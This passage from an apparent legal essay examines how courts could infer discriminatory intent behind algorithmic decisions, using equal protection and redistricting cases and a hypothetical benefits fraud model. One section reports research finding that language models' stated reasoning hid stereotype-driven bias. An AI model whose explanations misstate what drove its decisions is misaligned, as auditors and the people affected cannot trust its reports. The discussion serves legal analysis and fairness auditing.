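In 1971, a nonprofit housing company asked Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, to rezone 15 acres from single-family houses to allow 190 low- and moderate-income homes, and the village board refused. The company wanted the housing to be racially integrated, and only 27 of the village's 64,000 residents were Black.

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court found no proof of discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell explained that a challenger has to show that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, but not that it was the only reason or even the main one. He listed the kinds of evidence that could show this: the decision's effect, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time.

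Most of this evidence favored the village. The refusal did weigh more heavily on minorities, who made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes qualified them for the homes. But the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, followed its normal procedure and held extra hearings. Powell thought the case would have looked very different if the village had zoned the land for apartments and then changed the zoning when it learned of the plan for integrated housing.

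Proof of a discriminatory motive shifts the burden to the government, which can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive.

### What an auditor can collect

Powell's list carries over to software fairly well, because building a model involves many recorded human choices. The matches below are inferences.

| Evidence in *Arlington Heights* | What to collect for the fraud model |
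|---|---|
| Effect | Flag rates, error rates and paired-test results for each version |
| Historical background | Past findings of discrimination at the agency, and how investigators chose the cases in the training data |
| Sequence of events | Dated procurement files and change logs, such as an input added just after applications from group B rose |
| Unusual procedure | Skipped tests, missing signatures, a launch without the normal pilot |
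| Unusual criteria | Inputs, targets or thresholds that failed the agency's own validation rules |
| Official statements | Emails, meeting notes, comments in the code, and prompts |

An auditor should pay particular attention to the choice of target, meaning what the model learns to predict, because the IRS simulations showed that changing it can reverse a racial gap. The auditor should find out which targets the agency considered and why it rejected those it did not use.

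Overrides of validation rules can be even more revealing. Suppose the agency adds an input only if doing so raises the share of fraud caught by at least 1 percentage point. Postcode raises it by 0.2 points, but somebody includes it anyway, even though the agency rejected two other inputs with the same result. Powell thought a departure from the usual criteria was especially significant when those criteria strongly favored the opposite decision. The override may still have an innocent explanation, such as a vendor contract that fixed the inputs, so the auditor needs the reason recorded at the time.

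If a challenger proved that postcode was added to the model partly to flag more of group B, the same figures would again count against the agency. It would have to prove that it would have used postcode anyway, even though its own rule excluded postcode. Showing that the model would have flagged most of the same people without postcode would not prove this.

It also matters who made a statement. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), challengers argued that the government had ended protections for immigrants who arrived as children out of hostility to Latinos. They relied partly on President Trump's remarks. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for four justices on this point, gave those remarks little weight because they were remote in time and came from unrelated contexts. He looked mainly at the officials who had made the decision. A governor's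 hostile speech about a group might therefore count for less than a similar email from the analyst who set the model's threshold.

### Looking for the person with the purpose

Many people contribute to a fraud model, and those furthest from the final decision produced its training data. Suppose that some investigators disliked group B and pursued its members on weak evidence, and that the model later learned from their cases. Their hostility is relevant background, but courts do not automatically attribute an old motive to a new decision. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), the Supreme Court held that challengers to Texas's 2013 electoral maps had to prove that the legislature intended to discriminate when it adopted them. Texas did not have to prove that it had removed any discrimination behind the 2011 maps.

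Employment law sometimes counts the intent of people who influenced a decision but did not make it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital manager fired a technician after relying partly on accusations from supervisors who resented his service in the Army Reserve. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if a supervisor had acted out of that hostility, meant to get the technician fired, and helped cause the firing. The old fraud investigators may have been just as hostile, but they could not have meant to get people flagged by a model that did not yet exist. Searching for such intent behind a language model is hopeless, because millions of people wrote its training text without thinking about benefit applications.

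The vendor's engineers are closer to the decision. An engineer who added an input to catch more of group B had a discriminatory purpose, but the Constitution does not ordinarily bind the vendor. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), four justices wrote that a city is responsible for a subordinate's decision if its policymakers approve the decision "and the basis for it." By that reasoning, an agency that did not know why the engineer added the input has not adopted the engineer's motive. The humanities grants ruling does not resolve this problem, because the officials in that case could read ChatGPT's reasons.

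The agency's own officials are usually the best candidates, since they decide what to predict, which data to use and how many people to flag. *Staub* also fits them better. An analyst who lowers the threshold to flag more of group B intends that result, even if the director who approves the change doesn't know the analyst's purpose. *Staub* interprets a statute, however, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to the Constitution. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to legislatures because legislators are not agents of a bill's sponsor. A director who follows an analyst's recommendation looks more like the manager in *Staub* than like a legislator.

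A caseworker can also violate the Equal Protection Clause on their own, by treating similar files differently because of race. Auditors would naturally look for this in the log of caseworkers' overrides of the model, but that log would be poor evidence of why the agency adopted the model.

In *Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) suspects that the idea of a model having its own intent is too counterintuitive to find a place in constitutional law. Computer scientists have still tried to define such intent. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed that a system intends an outcome if it chose its action to bring that outcome about. One test is whether a different action would have served the system's goals just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

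This definition is close to *Feeney*'s distinction between acting "because of" an adverse effect and acting "in spite of" it. A model trained only to predict fraud would not score better for producing a larger racial gap, so by this definition it does not intend one. An AI agent with broader goals might have such an intention, but a court would still need a person or a public body to hold responsible.

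### When nobody wanted the outcome

Suppose the investigators looked for fraud mostly in group B's neighborhoods because that was where they had mostly found it before. The vendor trained its model on their records because no others existed. The agency bought the model because it was cheap, and the caseworkers followed it because they were busy. The model flags 10% of group B, although nobody involved wanted that result.

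Under *Davis*, this does not violate the Constitution, even though an honest person in group B is as badly off as if an official had planned it. The same problem arose with Test 21, so software did not create it.

Automation probably makes such cases more common. A challenger can look for a motive in each decision that 60 caseworkers make about whom to investigate. If a model chooses instead, only a few human decisions remain to examine, and they concern data and thresholds.

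### An agency that knows and carries on

If the director reads the audit report and keeps the model, that is a new choice that a court can examine, because *Feeney* covers decisions to keep a rule as well as decisions to adopt one. But the director can know that the model flags group B twice as often without intending that result.

Knowledge of a policy's discriminatory effects can still count as evidence of intent. In *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick* (1979), decided less than a month after *Feeney*, the Supreme Court allowed a trial judge to consider that a school board had continued to follow policies whose segregating effects it could predict. The board also had a history of deliberate segregation, so its knowledge was not the only evidence of intent.

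Of the other facts that could have the same effect, the most telling might be how the benefits agency handled a gap that hurt a different group. If an earlier audit had found too many flags in group A, and the agency had fixed the model within two weeks, it would need to explain why it did nothing for group B. In 1989, the law professor David Strauss proposed asking, more generally, whether the government would have made the same decision if the burden had fallen on white people instead. A court usually has to imagine the answer, but if an agency has run several audits, its responses to them may supply it.

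The auditor can also test the director's stated reason. If the director says the model finds fraud, the auditor can check how often its flags are correct. A false reason makes it easier to infer a racial motive but does not prove one, since officials also invent reasons to hide laziness or a bad contract. An order to hide the report or to stop collecting data on race would also make the inference easier. Refusing a change that would have shrunk the gap with no downside could be important too, though that depends on a comparison with other models.

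Some lawyers would argue instead that the agency was deliberately indifferent to discrimination, meaning that it knew about a serious wrong and responded in a clearly unreasonable way. Federal appeals courts have accepted evidence of deliberate indifference in equal protection claims against schools that ignored harassment. In *Gant v. Wallingford Board of Education* (1999), the Second Circuit considered whether school officials had been indifferent to racial harassment of a Black pupil. But it stressed that the claim ultimately depended on the officials' own purpose, and ruled for the school.

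*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) is a further obstacle. The government detained a Pakistani Muslim man after the September 11 attacks, and he sued senior officials over his treatment. The Supreme Court held that a supervisor is liable for discrimination only if he had a discriminatory purpose himself. Knowing of a subordinate's discriminatory purpose and going along with it is not enough.

The argument from indifference seems strongest when a paired test shows that changing only an applicant's name changes the model's output. The agency then knows that similar applicants are being treated differently because of a signal of race, much as a school knows that pupils are harassing a classmate because of race. If a racial gap in outcomes comes entirely from postcodes, the agency can answer that there was no unlawful discrimination for it to ignore.

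### Do algorithms make intent harder or easier to prove?

Huq thinks intent is the wrong thing to look for in algorithms. Looking for racial hostility "will almost never be fruitful," and a tool can burden a racial group without any hostility, through tainted training data or how its classifications work. Huq also notes that the Supreme Court has never precisely defined discriminatory purpose, and that courts have refused to infer it even from statistics about one district attorney's decisions over several years. That weakens the argument that *McCleskey* should matter less when a single model makes the decisions. Huq would instead judge criminal justice tools by whether they deepen racial stratification, counting their benefits to a minority group as well as their burdens.

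*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) makes a more technical objection. Courts learn about human intent from testimony, emails and memos, and from common sense about how people behave. A neural network spreads its calculations across thousands of artificial neurons, so it may be impossible to tell why it reached a decision. Its creators may not have foreseen what it would do, so it is hard to infer much about their intent from its output.

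Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argued that human minds are black boxes too, since people can lie about their reasons or not know them. An algorithm lets investigators rerun a decision with one fact changed. They also distinguished the algorithm that scores people from the process of building it, in which people choose the outcome to predict, the candidate inputs and the training data. An investigator can examine each choice separately and estimate how much of the gap it accounts for.

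Their argument depends on the law requiring organizations to keep this material and let investigators see it. An agency that bought a model on confidential terms may not have the training data or the right to demand it. Even in the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs needed a court order to get most of the documents.

With those records, Kleinberg and colleagues have the stronger argument about evidence. Bathaee is concerned that a black box hides why the model flagged a particular person, but the *Arlington Heights* inquiry concerns the people who chose the data, the target and the threshold, and a complicated model doesn't make their emails harder to read. Huq's objection is harder to answer, because even perfect records may show only that nobody wanted the gap.

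If negligence replaced intent as the standard, equal protection law would cover some of these cases. A court would then decide whether the agency took reasonable care, and could consider whether it tested the model before using it and what it did about the results. Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most AI tools help people make decisions rather than act alone, and that negligence law already governs many of the fields that use them, including medicine and financial advice.

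People use these models partly to detect things they could not detect themselves, which makes it hard for them to predict which outputs will be wrong. A caseworker looking at one score faces this difficulty, but it is much smaller for an agency that can compare the results of 10,000 applications.

Strict liability would go further and make a deployer pay for unjustified gaps no matter how careful it had been. Bathaee objects that people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee, but the objection is weak here because an agency can measure a racial gap without understanding its cause. Bathaee prefers a sliding scale. If AI merely assists a human decision-maker, the ordinary intent tests would apply. If it acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its users set and how closely they monitored it.

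Judges could not adopt negligence or strict liability under the Equal Protection Clause without abandoning *Davis*, but legislatures can use either standard. The duty of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, is essentially a negligence rule.

### Can the model's internals settle the question?

Researchers can now see more of what happens inside a model than they could when Bathaee wrote. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, whose realistic hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, also examined the models' internals in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks found directions in these numbers that tracked a candidate's race and sex. They edited the activations so that this information no longer varied between candidates,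 then ran the hiring task again. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

Changing the information about race inside the model changed the results, which is good evidence that this information contributed to the decisions. The evidence is imperfect because a direction that tracks race may also carry information about class or nationality. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

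The models' written reasoning was much less informative. Karvonen and Marks found that it sounded neutral and showed no sign of the bias. Miles Turpin and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models ambiguous stories about two people from different groups, added a weak clue pointing to one of them, and then switched the clue to the other. The models often treated the clue as important when it supported a stereotype and disregarded it when it did not, but their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

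An auditor can look for the same inconsistency. If the fraud model calls a missing payslip suspicious in letters with group B names but unimportant in otherwise identical letters with group A names, the stated reason cannot be the whole explanation. Lawyers use similar comparisons to show that an employer's reason is a pretext, from which they can infer that a person was hiding a motive. A model's inconsistent reasons show that its explanation is unreliable, but not that anyone at the agency had a hidden motive.

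So even excellent evidence that race affected a decision is not yet evidence of purpose, though it may matter more for a different argument. In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Deborah Hellman argues that equal protection contains two separate rules, one against treating people differently by race and one against officials intending to harm. If she is right, a challenger with a strong paired test or internal evidence could argue that the model breaks the first rule without claiming that officials intended harm.

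*Johnson v. California* (2005) offers some support. California temporarily separated new prisoners by race to prevent gang violence, and the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny without requiring proof of hostility. But prison officials deliberately sorted those prisoners by race. The benefits agency would reply that it never chose to use race and did not know that its model did. That reply is much less convincing if the agency keeps using the model after reading the audit, because it then knows that race affects the decisions and not only that the outcomes are unequal.

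### The intent test in Texas

Texas applies a similar test to private companies. Since January 1, 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has forbidden developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class." Under the next subsection, "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate."

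The words "by itself" allow a court to follow *Arlington Heights* and treat a gap as one piece of evidence among several. The statute does not define intent, so a Texas court would have to decide whether to adopt *Feeney*'s distinction. A 2024 draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was broader, covering unlawful "differential treatment or impact." *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) attributes the change to industry opposition and the Trump administration's preference for lighter regulation. The enacted version also dropped mandatory bias testing.

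The ban has large exceptions. A federally insured bank satisfies the ban by complying with banking laws, so the ban would add little to the rejected borrower's case. Insurers are largely exempt if they are already subject to insurance laws against unfair discrimination. A vendor that sells a fraud model in Texas is a developer under the law and has no such exemption.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so people whom a system treats unfairly cannot sue under it. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations. General descriptions are unlikely to reveal anyone's intent, but the attorney general can also request other relevant documents, which might include messages and change logs. A company then has 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Penalties range from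 $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one. A continuing violation can bring penalties of up to $40,000 a day.

A defendant also avoids liability if it discovers the violation through testing. This gives companies a reason to run audits, but it fits awkwardly with an intent requirement, because people who discriminate on purpose already know they are doing it. The defense makes more sense for a company that learns from an audit what one of its employees has done.

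Driscoll found that Texas had brought no lawsuits and collected no penalties under the law by June 5, 2026, and no discrimination case appears to have followed by early December. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI in October, but Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the claims concerned deception and harm to users, including children. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the suit as a consumer protection case.

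Enforcement may change under Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who was elected Texas attorney general in November, according to Klibanoff (2026) in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*. Axios reported in *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026) that Johnson said during the campaign that the state's AI laws fell short, partly because employers need not disclose when they use AI to decide whom to fire. He promised to send the legislature recommendations within 30 days of taking office. Workers have little reason to complain to the attorney general about a model's role in their dismissal if they do not know about it. A disclosure rule would inform them, but it would not prove anyone's intent.

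## Can a comparison with alternative models help to prove intent?

An official who keeps a model after learning of its racial gap can say that the gap is an unwanted side effect of catching fraud. This is harder to believe if another model would catch just as much fraud with a smaller gap. Suppose the benefits agency's auditor finds one:

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in group A | 400 (5%) | 440 (5.5%) |
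| Flags in group B | 200 (10%) | 160 (8%) |
| Total flags | 600 | 600 |
| Frauds caught | 300 | 300 |
| Honest people flagged | 300 | 300 |

The second model reduces the gap from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and requires no extra investigations. If the director rejects it, the goal of catching fraud does not explain that decision. Courts have developed rules for this kind of comparison in disputes over electoral districts, where experts use software to draw thousands of alternative maps.

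### Twenty thousand maps of South Carolina

If race is the main reason a state draws a congressional district as it does, the district has to survive strict scrutiny. But the Supreme Court held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims that a state drew districts to favor a political party. Racial and partisan motives can produce the same map. At least 90% of Black voters in South Carolina chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2020, so moving Democrats out of a district there also moves many Black voters.

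In *Easley v. Cromartie* (2001), the Court faulted challengers for not showing that North Carolina's legislature could have met its political goals in some other way. The Court later said in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017) that an alternative map could be "key evidence" of whether race or politics had shaped a district.

*Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024) shows how demanding this comparison can be. South Carolina's legislature wanted to make its District 1 more safely Republican. Its new map raised the party's projected vote share there by 1.36 points, to 54.39%, and left the Black share of the voting-age population at about 17%. The challengers' expert, Kosuke Imai, had a computer draw 20,000 maps without using race. On average, District 1 had a larger Black share in these maps than in the state's. The trial court ruled for the challengers, finding that the legislature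 had aimed for a Black share of about 17%.

Six Supreme Court justices disagreed. Imai's program did not account for party or for the legislature's preference for keeping existing districts together. District 1 would have voted Democratic in 91% of his simulated maps, and the average simulated map preserved 69% of the old District 1, compared with 83% in the state's map. Imai had therefore shown what a legislature with different goals might have drawn. Justice Samuel Alito added in the majority opinion that a suitable alternative map is easy to produce if one exists, so trial courts should infer that challengers who do not offer one could not draw it.

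Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Alexander*, argued that *Cooper* had treated an alternative map as "merely an evidentiary tool." She thought the majority's new inference was so strong that it amounted to requiring one.

### Louisiana's second district

About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black. After the 2020 census, its legislature drew six congressional districts, one with a Black majority. A federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting practices that leave minority voters with less opportunity than others to elect their preferred candidates. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, about 250 miles long, and a different group of voters challenged it as racial discrimination.

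On April 29, 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down the new map 6–3. Alito, again writing for the majority, accepted that complying with Section 2 can justify using race, but held that Section 2 did not require this district. He reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment, which Section 2 enforces, forbids only intentional discrimination. A state therefore violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

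In Alito's example of such evidence, a state's own districting algorithm produces numerous maps that include majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. This would support a strong inference of a racial motive. A court would not have to decide whether the legislature as a whole, some of its members or a hired mapmaker had that motive. This could greatly help people challenging automated systems, who also have trouble identifying whose motive was behind a decision.

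The challengers' alternative maps must meet two conditions, however:

- The challengers cannot use race as a criterion in drawing them.
- The maps must achieve all the state's lawful goals just as well as the state's own map. These can include winning a certain number of seats for one party or protecting particular incumbents.

The challengers to Louisiana's original map failed the second condition because their proposal would have put Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican whom the state wanted to protect, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

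The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the new standard as stricter than the old one, which required challengers to show that a map diluted minority votes but not that the state had acted for racial reasons.

### Kagan's circle

In her *Callais* dissent, Kagan imagines a round county in the middle of a state. The county is 90% Black, votes Democratic and forms one congressional district. The rest of the state is 90% white and votes Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and attaches each to a mostly white district, so the county's residents can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

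Under the majority's test, the state can answer that it wanted six safe Republican seats. Any map that keeps the county together will have a Democratic seat, so no alternative can qualify. Kagan added that where both groups support the same party, a state could choose another goal, such as protecting an incumbent or preserving an old district's core. She argued that Congress rewrote Section 2 in 1982 so that voters would not have to prove motive.

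She also thought it made no sense to forbid challengers from using race. They must show that another majority-minority district is possible, which is hard to do without considering where minority voters live. The Court had rejected a similar restriction three years earlier, in *Allen v. Milligan*.

The majority's reply is sound as a point about evidence, because a state may have rejected an alternative map for giving up something it lawfully wanted. But Kagan's objection is about who chooses the goals. If a state can define them as narrowly as it likes, the lack of a qualifying alternative is poor evidence that its motive was innocent.

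In *Bang, Bang, Bang*, the law professor Pamela Karlan (2026) describes how the Court applied *Callais* five weeks later. A trial court had found that Alabama drew its 2023 map partly to dilute Black votes, and rejected the state's partisan explanation. The trial court reconsidered the case after *Callais* and reached the same conclusion. On June 2, the Supreme Court nevertheless let Alabama use the map. Karlan argues that the Court should have deferred to the trial judges, who had studied an extensive record and knew the state's politics.

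### What refusing the second model would suggest

Applying these cases to a fraud model is an inference. The second model resembles the maps in Alito's example if it uses the agency's own data and satisfies all the agency's rules. The director could then use it to meet all the agency's stated goals while flagging 40 fewer people in group B. Rejecting that model without a reason would make it more plausible that the director wanted the larger burden on group B, which is what *Feeney* requires a challenger to prove.

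The evidence would be stronger if the auditor compared the current model with many alternatives. Suppose 1,000 models meet all the agency's goals, and 990 of them have a smaller gap than the one in use. Someone choosing among them at random would have a 1% chance of picking a model with a gap at least that large. If only 400 had a smaller gap, the agency's original choice would look ordinary. Even then, the director would need a reason to refuse a better model after seeing the comparison.

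The director might have a good reason not to switch models. The 300 frauds that the second model catches may involve much less money, or the model may rely on data that arrive too late. Caseworkers may be unable to explain its flags to applicants. Switching might cost $400,000, or the agency's lawyers might have warned that adopting a model because of its effect on racial groups could itself be unlawful.

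Under *Feeney*, any of these reasons would weaken the inference if it was the real reason for the refusal, even if it was not a very good one. The auditor should check the stated reason against the agency's earlier decisions. A director's claim that $400,000 was too expensive would be less convincing if the agency had recently paid the same amount for a trivial improvement in accuracy.

In a disparate-impact claim, by contrast, the reason must also be good enough to justify the practice. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, quote an early employment case, *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, in which a federal appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative costs does not justify an otherwise unlawful practice. Courts have since disagreed about how much an alternative may cost and whether it must be "equally effective" or only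 comparable.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a Title VII case, the Supreme Court said workers could show that another test would serve the employer's interests with less racial effect. Such a showing would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a pretext for discrimination.

### Why many models can be equally accurate

Suppose a model makes predictions about ten people and gets eight right. The two errors could fall on any of 45 pairs of people, so 45 different sets of predictions are equally accurate. In some of them, both errors harm members of the same group. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models are equally accurate. The fraud model wrongly flags 300 of 9,520 honest applicants, and another model could make the same number of mistakes about different people.

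Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate but less discriminatory one almost always exists. The main exception is a model that is already very accurate. Suppose, as before, that 320 people in group A and 160 in group B committed fraud. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, 4% of A and 8% of B, a gap of 4 percentage points.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this limit begins to matter. They score a model by subtracting a penalty for false alarms from the share of correct cases it finds. For the fraud model:

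score = share of fraud caught − λ × share of honest people flagged

The number λ sets how heavily false alarms count. A rule with no gap and at least as good a score exists if the current score is no higher than:

1 − min(people in B / all frauds, λ × people in A / all honest people) × difference in base rates

If λ is 5, this limit is:

1 − min(2,000/480, 5 × 8,000/9,520) × 0.04 ≈ 0.83

The agency's model catches 62.5% of fraud and flags 3.15% of honest people, so its score is 0.625 − 5 × 0.0315, or about 0.47, which is far below the limit. For example, a rule that flagged all 320 fraudulent applicants in A and 80 of the 160 in B would flag 4% of each group. It would catch 400 fraudulent applicants without flagging any honest ones.

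Nobody could build that rule without already knowing who had committed fraud. The calculation therefore disproves a claim that no fairer rule could be as accurate, but it does not show that a developer could have found such a rule from the information in the applications.

### How to search for a better model

Developers normally train many versions of a model to find an accurate one, trying different inputs, ways of filling in missing data and technical settings. Black and colleagues propose also measuring the gap between groups for each version. Among the versions whose performance is close enough to the best, the developer would then choose the one with the smallest gap.

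An independent monitor examined the machine learning model that the company Upstart uses to assess loan applicants, and found that it approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then looked for alternatives by trying every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings. Black and colleagues report that this search produced models with less disparate impact and comparable performance.

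They argue that companies covered by civil rights laws should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. The company has the data and is already testing alternatives, while a rejected applicant usually lacks both the data and the expertise. If the company found a less discriminatory model and rejected it, that model could be evidence against the company in a disparate-impact case. In an intent case, a failure to search is weaker evidence, because an agency that never looked did not knowingly turn down a less discriminatory model.

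Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two public datasets. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They sampled up to 100 versions at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap again on another set. The next table shows the changes relative to the average version for the larger dataset, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year.

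| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in performance score | How often the chosen version had the smallest gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | No significant change | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new starting points | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |

Even this crude method reduced the gap, and with random forests, which combine many decision trees, performance also improved. On the smaller German credit dataset, where the models had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no significant reduction.

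Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also showed that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires only meaningful improvements, a company therefore can't successfully object that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard.

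### What a search cannot guarantee

The table's last column shows why rejected models should be used cautiously as evidence. In 70% of cases, a developer using new starting points would have rejected the version that turned out best on new data. On the German data, the search picked the best version less than 2% of the time. A company that searches honestly can still leave a record of many rejected models that look better in hindsight.

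A model chosen through a search may also do worse than expected. When a developer chooses the model with the smallest measured gap out of 100, part of that model's apparent advantage is usually luck. On new applications, the agency's second model might flag 5.25% of group A and 9% of group B, a gap of 3.75 points rather than 2.5. It would still improve on the current model if that model's gap stayed at 5 points. The auditor should test both models on applications that the search did not use.

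A court has a harder problem, because challengers may have seen all the available data before proposing their alternative. Laufer and colleagues show that someone could then write a rule that scores perfectly on the old data, where the outcomes are known, and selects the same share of each group in the new data. Such a rule would be useless for the next applicant. They conclude that measured results cannot define a valid alternative. A court must also ask whether it can reasonably expect the alternative to work on new people, which is easier to judge when the alternative is the same type of model as the original.

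The data an agency had when it chose a model is especially important for judging intent. Suppose the agency chose between two models with the same accuracy and the same gap between groups on its test data, and the one it rejected later proves fairer. The later result is not evidence of why the agency made its choice. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available before deployment and using newer data to decide what should happen next.

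### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

A person challenging a large commercial model may be unable to train an alternative. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) try to show that a better model exists without training one. They use a curve called the Pareto frontier, which shows the lowest prediction error that models of a certain size can achieve for each gap between groups. Reducing the gap would make the predictions worse if the company's model is on the curve, but if the model is well away from it, the company could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

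Finding the frontier would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the frontier from small models. The challenger trains several small models with different penalties for unequal results, repeats this with different model sizes and amounts of data, and estimates the formula's constants from these models. The formula then predicts the frontier for models as large as the company's. In principle, as few as seven small models are enough. The challenger also needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the company's model size and the amount of data it used.

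The method depends on assumptions about how group membership relates to the outcome and about how well the best models fit each group. In simulations, the formula still worked when some of these assumptions were false. But Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, so its accuracy for real hiring or lending models is unknown.

Even a reliable prediction would be limited evidence of intent, since it would not show that the company knew about a better model. A court following *Alexander* might also insist on seeing the alternative model itself. Cen and colleagues suggest using the prediction more modestly, to support a request for the company's data or access to its model.

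### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

*Callais* interprets a voting statute, and courts need not apply its test to a benefits agency. The constitutional rule in *Alexander* is also specific to redistricting, where courts presume that legislatures act in good faith and require challengers to prove that race was the predominant factor. Under the ordinary rule from *Arlington Heights*, a challenger to the fraud model must show only that race was a motivating factor. An alternative model would help to prove this, but emails or other evidence might be enough without one.

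The agency could try to define its goals so that no alternative qualifies. For example, it might set a goal of catching at least 100 frauds in the postcodes where it has found most fraud before. If most people there belong to group B, the second model may fail that test. Black and colleagues warn that each added requirement reduces the number of qualifying models, and they want courts to make companies justify how they define performance. Their proposal suits a disparate-impact case, where the defendant must justify its practice. Under *Callais*, by contrast, a state may choose any goal the Constitution does not prohibit.

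The auditor should ask the agency to record its goals, minimum performance and acceptable costs before anyone searches for alternatives. In *Alexander*, the Court rejected the challengers' complaint that the state had first raised its partisan goal at trial, because legislators had discussed that goal in public debates. If the agency first mentions its postcode goal after the auditor presents the second model, it will have no similar record to rely on.

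The ban on using race is the most awkward difference. Cen and colleagues use group data to train their models. Laufer and colleagues train theirs without group data but use it to choose the model with the smallest gap between groups. Under a strict reading of *Callais*, neither kind of model would count as evidence. But Kagan noted that the majority did not explain what it means to "use" race, and Alito's own example requires someone to check the racial makeup of the districts after the algorithm has drawn them.

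An auditor can train 1,000 models without group data, keep every one that meets the agency's recorded goals, and only then measure the racial gap in each. The auditor should report all the results, including those that favor the agency. If nearly all the models have a smaller gap than the agency's current model, that result does not depend on anyone having selected a model by race.

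## May race or sex be used to correct a gap that an audit finds?

If the benefits agency's director adopts the auditor's second model, the agency will flag 40 fewer people in group B and 40 more in group A. A newly flagged applicant from group A could then sue, arguing that the agency changed models because of race.

The strength of that claim depends on how the agency used its data on race. "Correcting for bias" can mean any of four acts, which carry different legal risks. The ranking below is an inference, because no court has ruled on all four.

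| Act | Example | Legal risk | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | Estimating flag rates for groups A and B | Low | *Morales v. Daley*, on census questions |
| Choosing among neutral models | Adopting the second model because its gap is smaller | Moderate and disputed | *Ricci v. DeStefano*, on designing tests; *Coalition for TJ*, on school admissions |
| Training with group data | Penalizing the gap while fitting the model | Higher, with no ruling on point | Cases on racial classification, by analogy |
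| Setting thresholds by group | Flagging group A at a score of 70 and group B at 80 | Very high | *SFFA v. Harvard*; Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race |

With separate thresholds, an applicant who scores 75 would face investigation in group A but not in group B. The other three acts keep one rule for everyone, so two applicants with identical files get the same result. Opponents of race-conscious correction argue that a single rule can still discriminate if officials chose it for its racial effects.

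### New Haven's promotion exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop and run them. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) recounts, the consultants deliberately included extra minority firefighters in their research on the jobs, and put two minority members on every three-person panel of oral examiners. The results were still very unequal:

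| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

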